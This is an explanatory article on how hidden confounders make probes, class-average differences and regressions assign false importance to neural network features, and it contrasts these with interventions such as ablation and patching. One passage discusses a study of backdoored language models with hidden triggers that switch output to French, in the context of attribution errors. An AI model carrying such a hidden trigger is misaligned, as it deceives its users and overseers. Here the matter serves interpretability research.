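# Hidden confounding and false feature attributions in neural network interpretability

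## Background on attribution, regression and confounding

Interpretability research tries to identify which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. Much of it relies on statistical association. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records its internal quantities, and looks for the ones that correlate with the behaviour. All such comparisons are vulnerable to hidden confounding, which occurs when something the researcher did not measure affects both the internal quantities and the behaviour, so that they correlate even though neither causes the other.

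Suppose a researcher wants to find the units that cause a chatbot's toxic replies. The researcher labels the replies to a few thousand prompts as toxic or not, then ranks the units by how much more strongly they activate when the reply is toxic. Some of the prompts are about politics, and these both activate many units related to parties, elections and public figures and draw more toxic replies. The election units therefore rank high, even if switching them off would not change the toxicity. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) described this problem for language models in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*. They wrote that the search should return the units that are active during toxic replies, "not all generations on the politics topic".

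### What interpretability methods measure

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, and the activations of one layer at one token form a vector, often with thousands of entries. Each entry is called a neuron. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, which often makes a single neuron a poor unit of study. Researchers therefore also study directions in activation space, which are weighted combinations of neurons.

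"Feature" here means any internal quantity that a researcher treats as a candidate cause of a behaviour, whether a neuron, a direction or a unit of a sparse autoencoder. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, for a structure that both predicts a concept and causally influences it. That definition assumes that a feature is causal, which is the question at issue here.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to approximate an activation vector h as a sum, h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ. The directions dᵢ come from a large learned dictionary, and most of the strengths fᵢ are zero on any one input. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 16,384 directions for one layer of Google's open model Gemma-2-9B. Training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction without reference to any behaviour, so a direction's presence in the dictionary is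 no evidence that the original network uses it for anything in particular.

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that learns to predict a label from a network's activations. If a probe predicts toxicity well from one layer's activations, that layer carries information about toxicity, but the network may not use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as the difference between what a network encodes and what it uses.

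An attribution is a score for how far a feature is responsible for an output or behaviour. Researchers compute such scores in many ways, among them correlations, differences between class averages, probe weights, regression coefficients and gradients of the output. (Some papers use the word more narrowly. For Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, it means the approximate effect of one specified intervention.)

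An intervention sets a feature to a chosen value and reruns the network. Ablation sets it to zero or to an average, activation patching copies its value from a run on another input, and steering adds a multiple of a direction. Guo, Li and Chen point out that researchers usually find SAE features by observation but then use them by intervention. Observation is weaker evidence than intervention. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take the example of a model's refusals. If a layer's activations predict refusal accurately, the layer may cause the refusals, but an earlier concept that affects both the activations and the refusals would explain the data just as well. Interventions can distinguish these cases, but they require many more experiments, which is a large part of why observational scores remain in use.

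### Linear regression and the lasso

The ranking in the toxicity example scores each unit separately, so it cannot separate a unit from the others that fire alongside it. Linear regression fits all the units together. Let Y be the list of outcomes for n samples, and let X be the table of p feature values for each sample. Least squares chooses the coefficients β that minimize the squared error ‖Y − Xβ‖². The coefficient βⱼ is the change in the predicted outcome when feature j rises by 1 and the other features stay fixed.

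This works only if no feature is a linear combination of the others in the data. When p exceeds n, some nonzero vectors v satisfy Xv = 0, and adding any multiple of such a vector to β leaves every prediction unchanged. For example, if two features have identical values on every sample and the outcome equals that shared value, the coefficients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) fit equally well. Tibshirani (2012), in *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, notes that whenever p exceeds n, some variable has a positive coefficient in one solution and a negative coefficient in another, which makes the coefficients impossible to interpret. Interpretability datasets often have more features than samples. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, evaluated behaviour on 1,600 statements, about a tenth of the number of features in their dictionary.

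The lasso gets around the problem with an assumption, namely that only a few coefficients differ from zero. It minimises

½‖Y − Xβ‖² + λ Σ|βⱼ|,

where the researcher chooses the penalty weight λ, commonly by testing predictions on held-out data. The penalty on absolute values sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Tibshirani shows that if the entries of X come from a continuous distribution, the solution is unique with probability one, however large p is. With discrete or processed predictors, uniqueness can fail. In an example with five samples and ten variables, two algorithms returned two equally good solutions, one of which gave the fourth variable a coefficient of 0.497 and the other zero. Two lasso solutions can never give the same variable opposite signs, however. In the case of the identical features, the lasso rules out (5, −4) but cannot decide which of the two should carry the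 weight.

The uniqueness guarantee does not cover SAE units, which are exactly zero on most inputs and so do not follow a continuous distribution. The solution may still be unique in a given dataset.

Even when the lasso gives a unique answer, that answer can be wrong. The lasso does well when a few features drive the outcome and no unmeasured variable interferes. *Spectral Deconfounding via Perturbed Sparse Linear Models* (Ćevid, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2018) explains why it is inadequate otherwise. If an unmeasured variable affects the outcome, every feature that carries information about that variable is also associated with the outcome, so the assumption that only a few features matter no longer describes the data.

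### Observed and hidden confounders

A confounder is a variable that influences both the features and the outcome. If the researcher has observed it, standard methods can adjust for it. When the confounder is the prompt's topic, for example, the researcher can check whether a unit fires more on toxic replies among political prompts, and separately among cooking prompts. Adding topic to the regression as extra columns does much the same. The researcher can also reweight the samples so that topic and feature are no longer associated.

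Fotouhi and colleagues state the two classical conditions for these adjustments. First, every value of the supposed cause must be possible at every value of the confounder. If a unit fires on all political prompts, for example, its effect cannot be estimated by comparing political prompts with each other. Second, there must be no hidden confounders.

The second condition is hard to meet with text. A researcher can label topics, but prompts differ in many other ways that affect many units at once. *CausalDetox* (2026), a study of attention heads (the components that move information between tokens), lists topic, semantics and style as shared factors that make the heads' activations depend on one another. Adjusting for topic alone can leave confounding by semantics and style, and a researcher cannot add a factor to the regression if nobody has labeled it. Collecting more prompts of the same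 sort makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce its bias.

### The confounding model

The statistical literature on hidden confounding works with a pair of linear equations. In the notation of Guo, Ćevid and Bühlmann (2020), in *Doubly Debiased Lasso*, written for the whole sample at once, they are

Y = Xβ + Hφ + e

X = HΨ + E.

In the first equation, the outcome is the sum of the features' effects, the hidden confounders' effects that don't pass through the features, and noise. In the second, each feature is the sum of a part driven by the hidden confounders and a part of its own.

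| Symbol | Size | Meaning | In the toxicity example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y | n | outcome | toxicity of each reply |
| X | n × p | measured features | activity of each unit on each prompt |
| H | n × q | hidden confounders | how political each prompt is |
| β | p, of which k nonzero | effect of each feature on the outcome | which units produce toxicity |
| φ | q | effect of each confounder on the outcome, other than through X | extra toxicity that politics brings by other routes |
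| Ψ | q × p | loadings, the effect of each confounder on each feature | how strongly politics moves each unit |
| E | n × p | the part of X that H does not drive | a unit's activity apart from politics |
| e | n | noise | everything else |

The researcher observes Y and X and wants to estimate β. Under the model, the noise e is independent of everything else on the right-hand side, and E is uncorrelated with H. Both k and q are assumed to be small, so few features matter and there are few confounders. We can call β a causal effect only if we read the equations as describing how the data were generated. Guo, Ćevid and Bühlmann also allow a weaker reading, in which the equations describe only how the variables vary together.

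A prompt can affect a neural network's reply only through activations, but X rarely holds all of them, so the term Hφ still belongs in the equation. Politics can reach the reply through layers or token positions that the researcher did not record, or through the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct. It can also affect the labels after the network has finished, if the person or program that labels the replies judges political ones more harshly.

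Linearity is also a simplification, most clearly when the outcome is a yes-or-no label. *Latent confounding in high-dimensional nonlinear models* (Wang and Shah, 2025) extends the approach to outcomes that depend on Xβ + Hφ through a known increasing function, which covers logistic regression.

An ordinary regression of Y on X estimates β + b, where the perturbation b is the contribution of the confounders (derived in the next section). Without further assumptions, no amount of data on X and Y alone is enough to separate β from b.

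### Artefacts and shortcuts

An attribution artefact is a high score for a feature that the network does not use for the behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen give an example from Gemma-2-9B, which completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. A test based on association selected 39 SAE units for this type of question. Zeroing the top-ranked unit barely changed the probability, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked unit raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter of the size. The researchers picked this case after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates that a unit's rank and its effect can differ, but not how often they do. They do not trace the difference to a hidden confounder.

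In one model, Tiwari and colleagues removed features that a truth probe weighted heavily but to which the model's answer was not especially sensitive, and 6% of its True/False answers flipped. Removing features that ranked high by both measures flipped 13% to 27%, depending on how many were removed, while removing random features flipped 1%. At least some of the features that only the probe ranked highly therefore affected the answers, but they were a poor guide to what drove the answers.

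An ablation that has no effect does not quite prove that a network ignores a concept. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, deleted the direction that a probe had found, trained a new probe on what remained, and recovered the original accuracy in every case tested, because the same information was also present elsewhere in the layer. Calling a feature an "artefact" is therefore a claim about that feature, and the network may well use the concept in some other form.

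Chance also produces artefacts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports nominally significant correlations between film-review sentiment and the activations of a language model with random weights. Correcting for the number of tests guards against such chance correlations but not against confounding, because the correlations a confounder produces are real and become more significant as the sample grows.

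A shortcut is a feature that the network does use, though it is only correlated with what the task is about. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that texts on a non-political topic scored far higher for toxicity than texts on a political one, the reverse of the pattern in the opening example. Replacing topic keywords such as "stupid" and "surveillance" with neutral paraphrases shrank the difference by roughly 90%. The paper calls these effects "lexical artifacts", but they are shortcuts as defined here, because changing the words changed the scores.

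In the confounding model, an artefact is a feature with βⱼ = 0 that gets its score from bⱼ, whereas a shortcut has a nonzero βⱼ. A good correction for hidden confounding should therefore bring the artefact's score to zero but leave the shortcut with a nonzero score. Removing the shortcut itself requires changing the network or its training data.

### Where the correction methods come from

Geneticists encountered this problem early. People of different ancestry differ in many genetic variants, and they may also differ in diet, climate or medical care, so variants that do nothing can appear to raise the risk of a disease. Geneticists call this population structure. Laboratory work can add another confounder, the batch effect, when samples processed on the same day or machine are distorted in the same way across a large share of the measurements. According to Ćevid and colleagues, the most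 prominent remedy in practice is to compute the top few principal components of the data, which are the directions along which the samples vary most, and adjust for them as substitutes for the hidden variable.

Wang and Shah note that finance has the same structure, with a few market-wide factors moving the returns of most stocks together. The literature on factor models covers how to recover such factors from the many series they move.

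Econometricians call a predictor endogenous if it is correlated with the error term, which can result from hidden confounding or measurement error. Their classic tool is the instrumental variable, which shifts a predictor but has no other connection to the outcome. For example, a lottery that assigns people to a training course can serve as an instrument for estimating the course's effect on wages. But the method needs at least as many instruments as confounded predictors, as Guo, Ćevid and Bühlmann point out, and finding even one credible instrument takes considerable knowledge of the field, so the method is rarely practical for thousands of features.

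Spectral deconfounding (Ćevid et al., 2018) and the doubly debiased lasso (2020) assume dense confounding, meaning that each hidden confounder affects many of the measured variables, as a batch effect or a market swing does. Such a confounder leaves a large common pattern in X. Both methods shrink that pattern, and they need neither instrumental variables nor an estimate of the confounder.

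## How a hidden common cause puts weight on the wrong features

An ordinary regression estimates β + b, where β is the vector of true coefficients and b is the perturbation from the hidden confounders. We can derive a formula for b that shows which features gain false weight and how much.

### Deriving the perturbation

In the confounding model the outcome is Y = Xβ + Hφ + e. The researcher has no column for H, so the regression can account for Hφ only as far as the features predict it. Let b be the coefficients that predict Hφ from X with the least squared error, over the whole population and not just one dataset. Then

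Hφ = Xb + r,

where the remainder r has no correlation with any feature. (If it had, adjusting that feature's coefficient would improve the prediction.) Substituting this into the model gives

Y = X(β + b) + (r + e).

Ćevid and colleagues call this a perturbed linear model. It has the form of an ordinary regression, so least squares recovers β + b.

The condition on r determines b. Zero correlation means Cov(X, Hφ − Xb) = 0, and therefore Cov(X)b = Cov(X, H)φ. We can scale the confounders to have variance 1 and no correlation with one another, since the loadings absorb any change of scale. Because X = HΨ + E, and E is uncorrelated with H, the covariance of X with H is then just Ψᵀ. Hence

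b = Cov(X)⁻¹Ψᵀφ, where Cov(X) = ΨᵀΨ + Cov(E).

The vector Ψᵀφ contains each feature's covariance with the confounders' effect on the outcome. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap in the information the features carry.

Wang and Shah work out the simplest case, with one confounder and independent remainders of variance 1. Write γ for the confounder's loadings on the p features and δ for its effect on the outcome. Then Cov(X) = γγᵀ + I, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying γ by this matrix gives (1 + ‖γ‖²)γ, so multiplying γ by the inverse divides it by the same factor, and

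b = γδ / (1 + ‖γ‖²).

Here ‖γ‖² is the sum of the squared loadings. Each feature's false weight is proportional to its own loading, but the loadings of all the features enlarge the denominator.

### Scoring features one at a time

Suppose a researcher records 100 features, each equal to H plus its own independent noise, with H and every noise term having variance 1. In the toxicity example, H is how political the prompt is. Only the first feature affects the outcome, and H has an effect of its own:

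Y = X₁ + H + e.

The true coefficients are 1 for X₁ and 0 for the other 99 features, which are idle.

If the researcher regresses Y on one feature at a time, each slope is the feature's covariance with Y divided by the feature's variance, which is 2 for every feature. X₁ has a covariance of 3 with Y, so its slope is 1.5. Each of the 99 idle features has a covariance of 2 with Y, half because it shares H with X₁ and half because H also affects Y directly. Its slope is therefore 1.0, which equals the true effect of X₁.

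Other common scores have the same problem. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that, for a single activation, the correlation with the target determines the probe coefficient up to rescaling, as does the difference between class averages when the target is binary. According to *ICON decomposition* (2026), linear probes and similar methods are largely re-derivations of variable importance measures, developed without drawing on the statistics literature about those measures.

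Geneticists use the same kind of score when they regress the activity of thousands of genes, one by one, on a variable such as disease status. In *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2015) show that a hidden factor adds a confounding term to the direct effect in each gene's slope. This term is the gene's loading on the factor times the factor's association with the disease. If the disease directly affected few genes and nothing confounded the data, the t-statistics (slopes divided by their standard errors) would mostly follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. In three real datasets, the histograms of t-statistics were variously skewed, off centre, too wide or too narrow, and the paper's test for confounding was positive in all three.

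Confounding can also hide a feature that matters. If H's effect on the outcome were −2 instead of 1, the covariance of X₁ with Y would be exactly zero, while every idle feature would have a slope of −0.5. Statisticians call this kind of cancellation unfaithfulness. *High-dimensional variable selection* (2007) describes one-at-a-time regression as extremely susceptible to it and the lasso as less so, but adds that unobserved variables can cause it in all the methods it considers. In this example, a joint regression on all 100 features would still detect X₁, giving it a coefficient of 0.98.

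### Scoring features together

In the original example, H has an effect of 1 and all the loadings are 1, so ‖γ‖² = 100 and the formula gives every feature a false weight of 1/101, or about 0.0099. A joint regression therefore assigns 1.0099 to X₁ and 0.0099 to each idle feature. This is much more accurate than scoring features one at a time because the average of the 100 features equals H plus noise with a variance of only 0.01, so the regression can closely approximate H with a small weight on each feature.

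Together, those small weights account for nearly all of the confounder's effect. The combined term Xb is the sum of all the features divided by 101, and its variance is 100/101, or about 0.99, compared with 1 for H.

With four such features, each false weight would be 1/5, or 0.2, and X₁ would get 1.2. The one-at-a-time slopes would still be 1.5 and 1.0, since they do not depend on the number of other features. Density therefore makes each false weight smaller without reducing the total, which is 0.8 with four features and 0.99 with a hundred. If H affected X₇ alone, with a loading of 1, X₇ would get a false weight of 0.5. The data would look the same as if X₇ had a real effect of that size, and Ćevid and colleagues use this kind of case to explain why they need some density assumption.

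Joint weights can also be misleading where one-at-a-time scores are not. Suppose the outcome is H itself, one feature records H plus a distraction D, and a second feature records only D. The best prediction is the first feature minus the second, so the second, which statisticians call a suppressor variable, gets a weight of −1 although it has no connection with H or the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows that a score based on each feature's covariance with the model's output gives a suppressor no importance. The formula for b covers this case too. Because the remainders of the two features are correlated, false weight is no longer proportional to the loadings, and even a feature that the confounder does not affect can receive it.

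When there are far more samples than features, dense confounding adds little bias to any single coefficient. Nava, Bühlmann and Sigrist (2026), in *Spectrally Deconfounded Gradient Boosting*, note that this helps explain why least squares can become nearly unbiased as the number of features grows. But when features outnumber samples, the researcher needs a penalised method such as the lasso, and for such methods the size of Xb matters as well as the size of b.

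Xb is large because of b's direction. In the 100-feature example, the data have variance 101 along the direction in which all features rise together and variance 1 in every perpendicular direction. The perturbation b lies exactly along the high-variance direction and contributes a variance of 0.99. A vector of the same length in a random direction would contribute about 0.02 on average. In simulations with 200 samples, 600 features and six confounders, Ćevid and colleagues rotated b at random without changing its length, and the plain lasso became substantially more accurate. Their remedy addresses this alignment by shrinking the data along the high-variance directions.

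### What the lasso does with confounded data

The lasso has an exact solution in the 100-feature example if we assume unlimited data and divide the error term, ½‖Y − Xβ‖², by the number of samples. For any penalty weight λ below 1, each of the 99 idle features has a coefficient of (1 − λ)/101, and X₁ has a coefficient of 1 + (1 − λ)/101. At λ = 1, the idle coefficients reach zero and the coefficient of X₁ is 1. Larger penalties shrink the coefficient of X₁ below 1.

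So a penalty equal to the effect of H on the outcome gives the true coefficients, but the researcher cannot observe that effect. Exact recovery also relies on the equal loadings. If any idle feature had a larger loading on H than X₁ has, no penalty would return the true coefficients.

In *Causal Regularization*, Janzing (2019) studies this possibility more generally. Penalties usually serve to prevent overfitting, so their weight normally falls towards zero as data accumulate. Janzing shows that keeping the penalty, even with unlimited data, can reduce confounding bias if the features and the error term are random mixtures of the same hidden sources. He asks readers not to quote this result without mentioning its strong assumptions.

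Cross-validation, which chooses λ by testing predictions on held-out data, does not find the right penalty. If e has variance 1 in the example, the true coefficients predict the outcome with a mean squared error of 2, while β + b has an error of 1.01. Held-out data from the same population contain the same confounding, so cross-validation selects a penalty near zero. Ćevid and colleagues also report that it tends to choose a smaller penalty than the best one for recovering β.

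Good predictions are not evidence that the coefficients are correct. Lin, Feng and Li (2013) warn in *Regularization Methods for High-Dimensional Instrumental Variables Regression* that a penalised regression that ignores confounding is likely to explain more of the variance than the causal effects do.

In a finite sample, chance differences mean the idle features no longer get equal weights. The lasso keeps some and drops others, and may select different ones in a new sample. Fan and Liao (2012), in *Endogeneity in high dimensions*, simulated 200 samples of 50 features, of which five mattered, and let the outcome's noise term influence all 45 idle features. They used SCAD, a relative of the lasso that penalises large coefficients less. With a penalty of 0.1, it selected all five true features and an average of 35 idle ones. With a penalty of 1, it selected only 2.6 idle features on average,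 but also only 3.6 of the five true ones.

### Why more samples do not remove the bias

Janzing observes that confounding adds an error term of the same mathematical form as the one from overfitting, in which a regression fits chance correlations between the noise and the features. Chance correlations shrink as the sample size n grows, but the formula for b does not contain n, so the error from confounding remains.

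More data can make the artefacts look more convincing. If e has variance 1 in the 100-feature example, each coefficient in the joint regression has a standard error of about 1/√n. With 10,000 samples the standard error is 0.01, roughly the size of the false weights, so most idle features' weights would not differ significantly from zero. With a million samples it is 0.001, so the false weights would be about ten standard errors from zero, and all 99 idle features would pass a significance test.

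Penalised methods have the same limitation. Fan and Liao prove that if even one feature correlates with the error term, penalised least squares with a vanishing penalty cannot both estimate the true coefficients correctly and reliably discard the features whose true coefficients are zero. This holds even if the correlated feature's own true coefficient is zero. Lin and colleagues describe the limit of the estimates as a "least false" parameter, the best approximation that a model without confounding allows, and prove that its distance from the true coefficients does not vanish.

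Under dense confounding, it does help to measure more features that the same confounders affect. In simulations by Ćevid and colleagues with a fixed number of features, the error fell as the sample size grew but seemed to level off above zero, even after their correction. In their theory, the error reaches zero only when the number of features grows as well.

### Confounding and mere correlation

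Features can share a common cause that has no effect of its own on the outcome. Suppose the 100 features are as before but the outcome is now Y = X₁ + e. Every pair of features still has a correlation of 0.5, but φ = 0, so b = 0 and the target of a joint regression is the true coefficients.

| Score | H also affects the outcome directly | H only makes the features correlate |
|---|---|---|
| X₁, one at a time | 1.5 | 1.0 |
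| Idle feature, one at a time | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| X₁, joint regression | 1.0099 | 1 |
| Idle feature, joint regression | 0.0099 | 0 |

One-at-a-time scores are still wrong for the idle features in the second column. H still affects the outcome through X₁, and regressing the outcome on X₂ alone leaves X₁ out, so H confounds that regression. It does not confound the joint regression, which includes X₁. Whether a common cause is a hidden confounder depends on which features the researcher includes.

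Correlation also makes joint estimates less stable. Fan, Ke and Wang (2016), in *Factor-Adjusted Regularized Model Selection*, simulated 100 samples of 200 equally correlated features, ten of which affected the outcome, with no confounding. As the correlation rose from 0 towards 0.95, the lasso selected false features earlier and recovered the exact set of true features less often.

The irrepresentable condition explains this. For the lasso to select the right features reliably, the absolute coefficients from regressing an idle feature on the true ones must add up to less than 1, with some margin. With ten true features, the sum is 0.91 at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.995 at a correlation of 0.95. The condition still holds, so enough data would give the right selection, but the margin is so small that 100 samples are far too few.

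The damage looks smaller when measured by the total error in the coefficients rather than by whether the method selects exactly the right features. When Ćevid and colleagues reran their simulations with correlated features but b set to zero, the plain lasso did about as well as their corrected methods.

A researcher cannot tell from the features alone whether their common cause also affects the behaviour by another route, because Cov(X) is the same either way. A strong common pattern in the activations shows only that the features share a cause.

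## Which interpretability methods hidden confounding can mislead

Whether hidden confounding can bias an attribution depends on why the feature varies. In an ablation or patching experiment, the researcher changes the feature and reruns the network on the same input, whereas a probe or regression compares different inputs, which usually differ in much more than that feature.

| Method | What the researcher compares | Can a hidden confounder bias the score? |
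|---|---|---|
| Ablation, patching, steering | the same input with and without the edit | no |
| Gradients | the same input with the feature moved very slightly | no |
| Shapley values, marginal version | an input with some features redrawn independently of the rest | no |
| Shapley values, conditional version | an input with some features redrawn to fit the rest | yes |
| Differences between class averages, concept vectors | groups of inputs | yes, unless the researcher assigns the class at random |
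| Probes and regressions on features | many inputs at once | yes, unless the features form a complete cut (explained below) |

### Changing a feature in a frozen network

A network with fixed weights computes its output from its input alone, apart from any random sampling of tokens. If a researcher runs the same political prompt with and without setting a unit to zero, the topic is the same in both runs, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

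Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, set this out formally. They treat the network as a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable is a function of its direct causes. Each layer is a function of the one before it, and outside factors determine the inputs. Their account allows the inputs to share a hidden cause. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to match because they show the same object, but someone with a paintbrush could recolour one and leave the other alone. Intervening on one input therefore leaves the distribution of the others unchanged. The attribution of input xᵢ at the value α is

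E[y | do(xᵢ = α)] − baseline,

where do(xᵢ = α) means that the researcher sets the input to α, and the baseline is the average of the first term over all the values xᵢ can take. A researcher can compute the first term by fixing xᵢ, drawing the other inputs from the data and averaging the outputs. Chattopadhyay and colleagues approximate it with a Taylor expansion, which needs only the means and covariances of the inputs.

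In one experiment, researchers trained a small recurrent network to classify sequences whose class depended on the first three numbers. Replacing the first number with noise changed 1,956 of a million predictions, but replacing the third changed none, so the network had learned to ignore it. Their method gave the third number a score of zero. Integrated gradients, a standard method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, gave it a positive score. The researchers attributed this to the strong correlations between the inputs.

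The argument also applies to a hidden layer, because neurons in the same layer do not affect one another. It needs more care when a network's outputs become its later inputs, as when a language model generates text. Editing one token's activations then changes the tokens that follow, so the researcher has to rerun the generation with the edit in place.

Computing Shapley values can involve an observational comparison, even though the method seems to be about the network alone. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when the feature's value becomes known, taken over all the orders in which the features could become known. To compute the expected output, the researcher has to draw values for the features that are still unknown. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a function that returns x₁ and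 ignores x₂. In their data, the two features are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1 and the researcher draws the unknown x₁ to fit the known x₂, learning x₂ first raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1. Learning x₂ second changes nothing, so the ignored feature gets an average score of 0.25. If the researcher draws x₁ without regard to x₂, the score is zero.

Janzing and colleagues prove that independent draws give the effect of an intervention. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes the drawback that such draws produce inputs unlike any in the data, such as x₁ = 0 with x₂ = 1. It also describes an opposing view that crediting an unused feature can be useful, for instance to reveal that a lending model relies on a proxy for race.

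### What interventions leave open

An intervention can estimate an effect without confounding, but the effect is often narrower than the one the researcher has in mind. Joshi and colleagues explain that patching supports a claim about the average effect over a particular set of prompts. For example, a unit might raise toxicity on political prompts and do nothing on cooking prompts. If most of the test prompts are political, the average effect is correct for that set but misleading about the unit in general.

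Patching can also mislead because the new value comes from a run on another prompt, so it reflects every difference between the two prompts that the feature responds to. If the toxic prompt in each pair is about politics and the harmless one is about cooking, patching can lead researchers to mistake a feature that responds to politics for one that responds to toxicity. The network may well use that feature, but the experiment does not show that it has anything to do with toxicity itself.

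Features that bundle several concepts cause similar problems. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives the example of an "age" direction computed from a biased dataset, such as one of mostly old men. Adding this direction changes gender as well as age, so the effect is real but the label is wrong. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, describe an earlier experiment in which patching the apparently correct direction changed the behaviour as expected, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it in the same subspace.

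An attribution can also mislead without a confounder if it measures a feature's effect on the wrong outcome. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies backdoors, hidden triggers that switch a model to a different behaviour, in this case involving French output. It scores SAE features by gradient times activation, which approximates the effect of ablating each one. In late layers, a feature can score highly because it helps produce the French words, even when intervening on it does not control the backdoor. A high score therefore doesn't show that the feature triggers the French output, which is what the researcher wants to know.

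### Comparing recorded activations

Probes, class averages and regressions have no such protection against confounding. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about which components matter. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supports. They caution that this may be partly because the field's vocabulary is unsettled.

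The bias is easy to calculate for a difference between class averages. Suppose political content adds a vector ψ to a layer's activations, and 90% of the toxic examples are political but only 20% of the others are. The difference between the two averages then contains 0.7ψ regardless of what toxicity contributes, and this term can dominate the result if ψ is large.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, planted a confounder of this kind. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, and sorted the prompts into five topic groups. For each concept they built two training sets of the same size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group. They then computed a steering vector by subtracting the mean of all the concepts' average activations from the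 concept's own average. The vector from the skewed data had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction (1 would mean parallel). The steering score, which combines concept expression, fluency and relevance on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

Removing the component along the known topic direction raised the score to 0.583. This is good evidence that the topic caused the loss, because the researchers had planted the confound and knew its direction. But a 90% skew is extreme, so we can't infer from this experiment how much topic information ordinary steering vectors contain.

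Confounding can be just as severe in less artificial cases. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) studies models that decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On contradictory pairs, a model succeeds almost exactly when it answers "contradiction" rather than "entailment". A vector that contrasts successes with failures therefore mostly captures a preference for one answer, not the better reasoning it is meant to capture. Steering with a related vector, taken from the first principal component of the same contrasts, reduced accuracy on entailment items to 44.2%.

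### When the features form a complete cut

A regression on recorded activations has no hidden confounding if X contains every activation on some complete cross-section of the route from prompt to output. A prompt affects the output only through activations, so a confounder such as politics then has no separate path to the output. In the confounding model, this means φ = 0, so the perturbation b is also zero. Janzing and colleagues make the same point about a network's inputs. If the regression includes all the inputs, their common cause can stay unobserved because the inputs block its path to the output.

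In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, such a cut exists. Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, write the update as

h_l = h_{l−1} + (outputs of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP),

where h_l is the residual stream after layer l and the MLP is a block that processes each position separately. Later layers receive information about the prompt only through the residual stream. Recording h_l at every position therefore gives a complete cut.

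Most studies record less than this, and each omission gives the confounder a way around X:

- *One token position.* Attention heads in later layers also read from the other positions. Averaging over positions, as Xenos and colleagues do, loses information as well.
- *One block.* In the equation above, h_{l−1} passes to the next layer alongside the outputs of the heads and the MLP, so a researcher who records only the MLP misses whatever h_{l−1} carries.
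- *Selected features.* If the network uses a feature that the researcher left out, and politics moves that feature, its effect becomes part of Hφ.
- *SAE units.* Part of the route runs through the reconstruction error and not through any unit. *LLM Forensics*, for example, has to add this error back during the forward pass to keep the model's output the same.

Researchers rarely discuss whether their features are complete. Lin and Liu list completeness among the assumptions behind both SAE and patching studies. None of the ten papers they read had a section on such assumptions. Two coders found no such section in 30 more papers, though they worked only from titles, abstracts and publication details.

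Could a researcher avoid the whole problem by recording a complete cut? In principle yes, but there are at least four difficulties.

Even a small model such as Phi-3-mini has activation vectors of 3,072 numbers, so a 100-token text gives 307,200 features. With a few thousand samples, the researcher needs the lasso or a similar method, and correlations among the features make its selections unreliable even when φ = 0.

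A cut at layer 10 through the prompt's positions alone covers only the first generated token. When the model processes that token to produce the next one, its lower layers attend directly to the prompt's lower-layer activations, bypassing the cut. For a longer reply, X must also include layer 10 at the generated positions.

The outcome must also depend only on the output. This condition fails if a judge rating toxicity reads the prompt as well as the reply.

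The remaining difficulty is that networks are not linear. Suppose the output is X₁², where X₁ follows a standard normal distribution, and X₂ is X₁² plus independent noise with the same variance as X₁². The output does not depend on X₂, and there is no hidden confounder because X₁ is in the regression. But a linear regression gives X₂ a weight of 0.5 and X₁ a weight of zero. A complete cut rules out confounding by omitted variables but does not guarantee that a linear model's weights reflect which features the network uses.

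### When the outcome is an external label

Many probes predict something that the network did not produce, such as whether a statement is true or what a prompt is about. Changing an activation cannot make a false statement true, so if we interpret the feature coefficients in the confounding model as causal effects, they are all zero for such an outcome. Any weight that a probe assigns to a feature must then reflect an association other than the feature's effect on the outcome.

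Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues analyze this problem for brain recordings in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015). They distinguish experiments in which the condition comes before the brain activity, such as a sound, from those in which it comes after, such as a hand movement. They also distinguish encoding models, which predict activity from the condition, from decoding models, which predict the condition from activity. A difference between class averages is a simple encoding model, and a probe is a decoding model.

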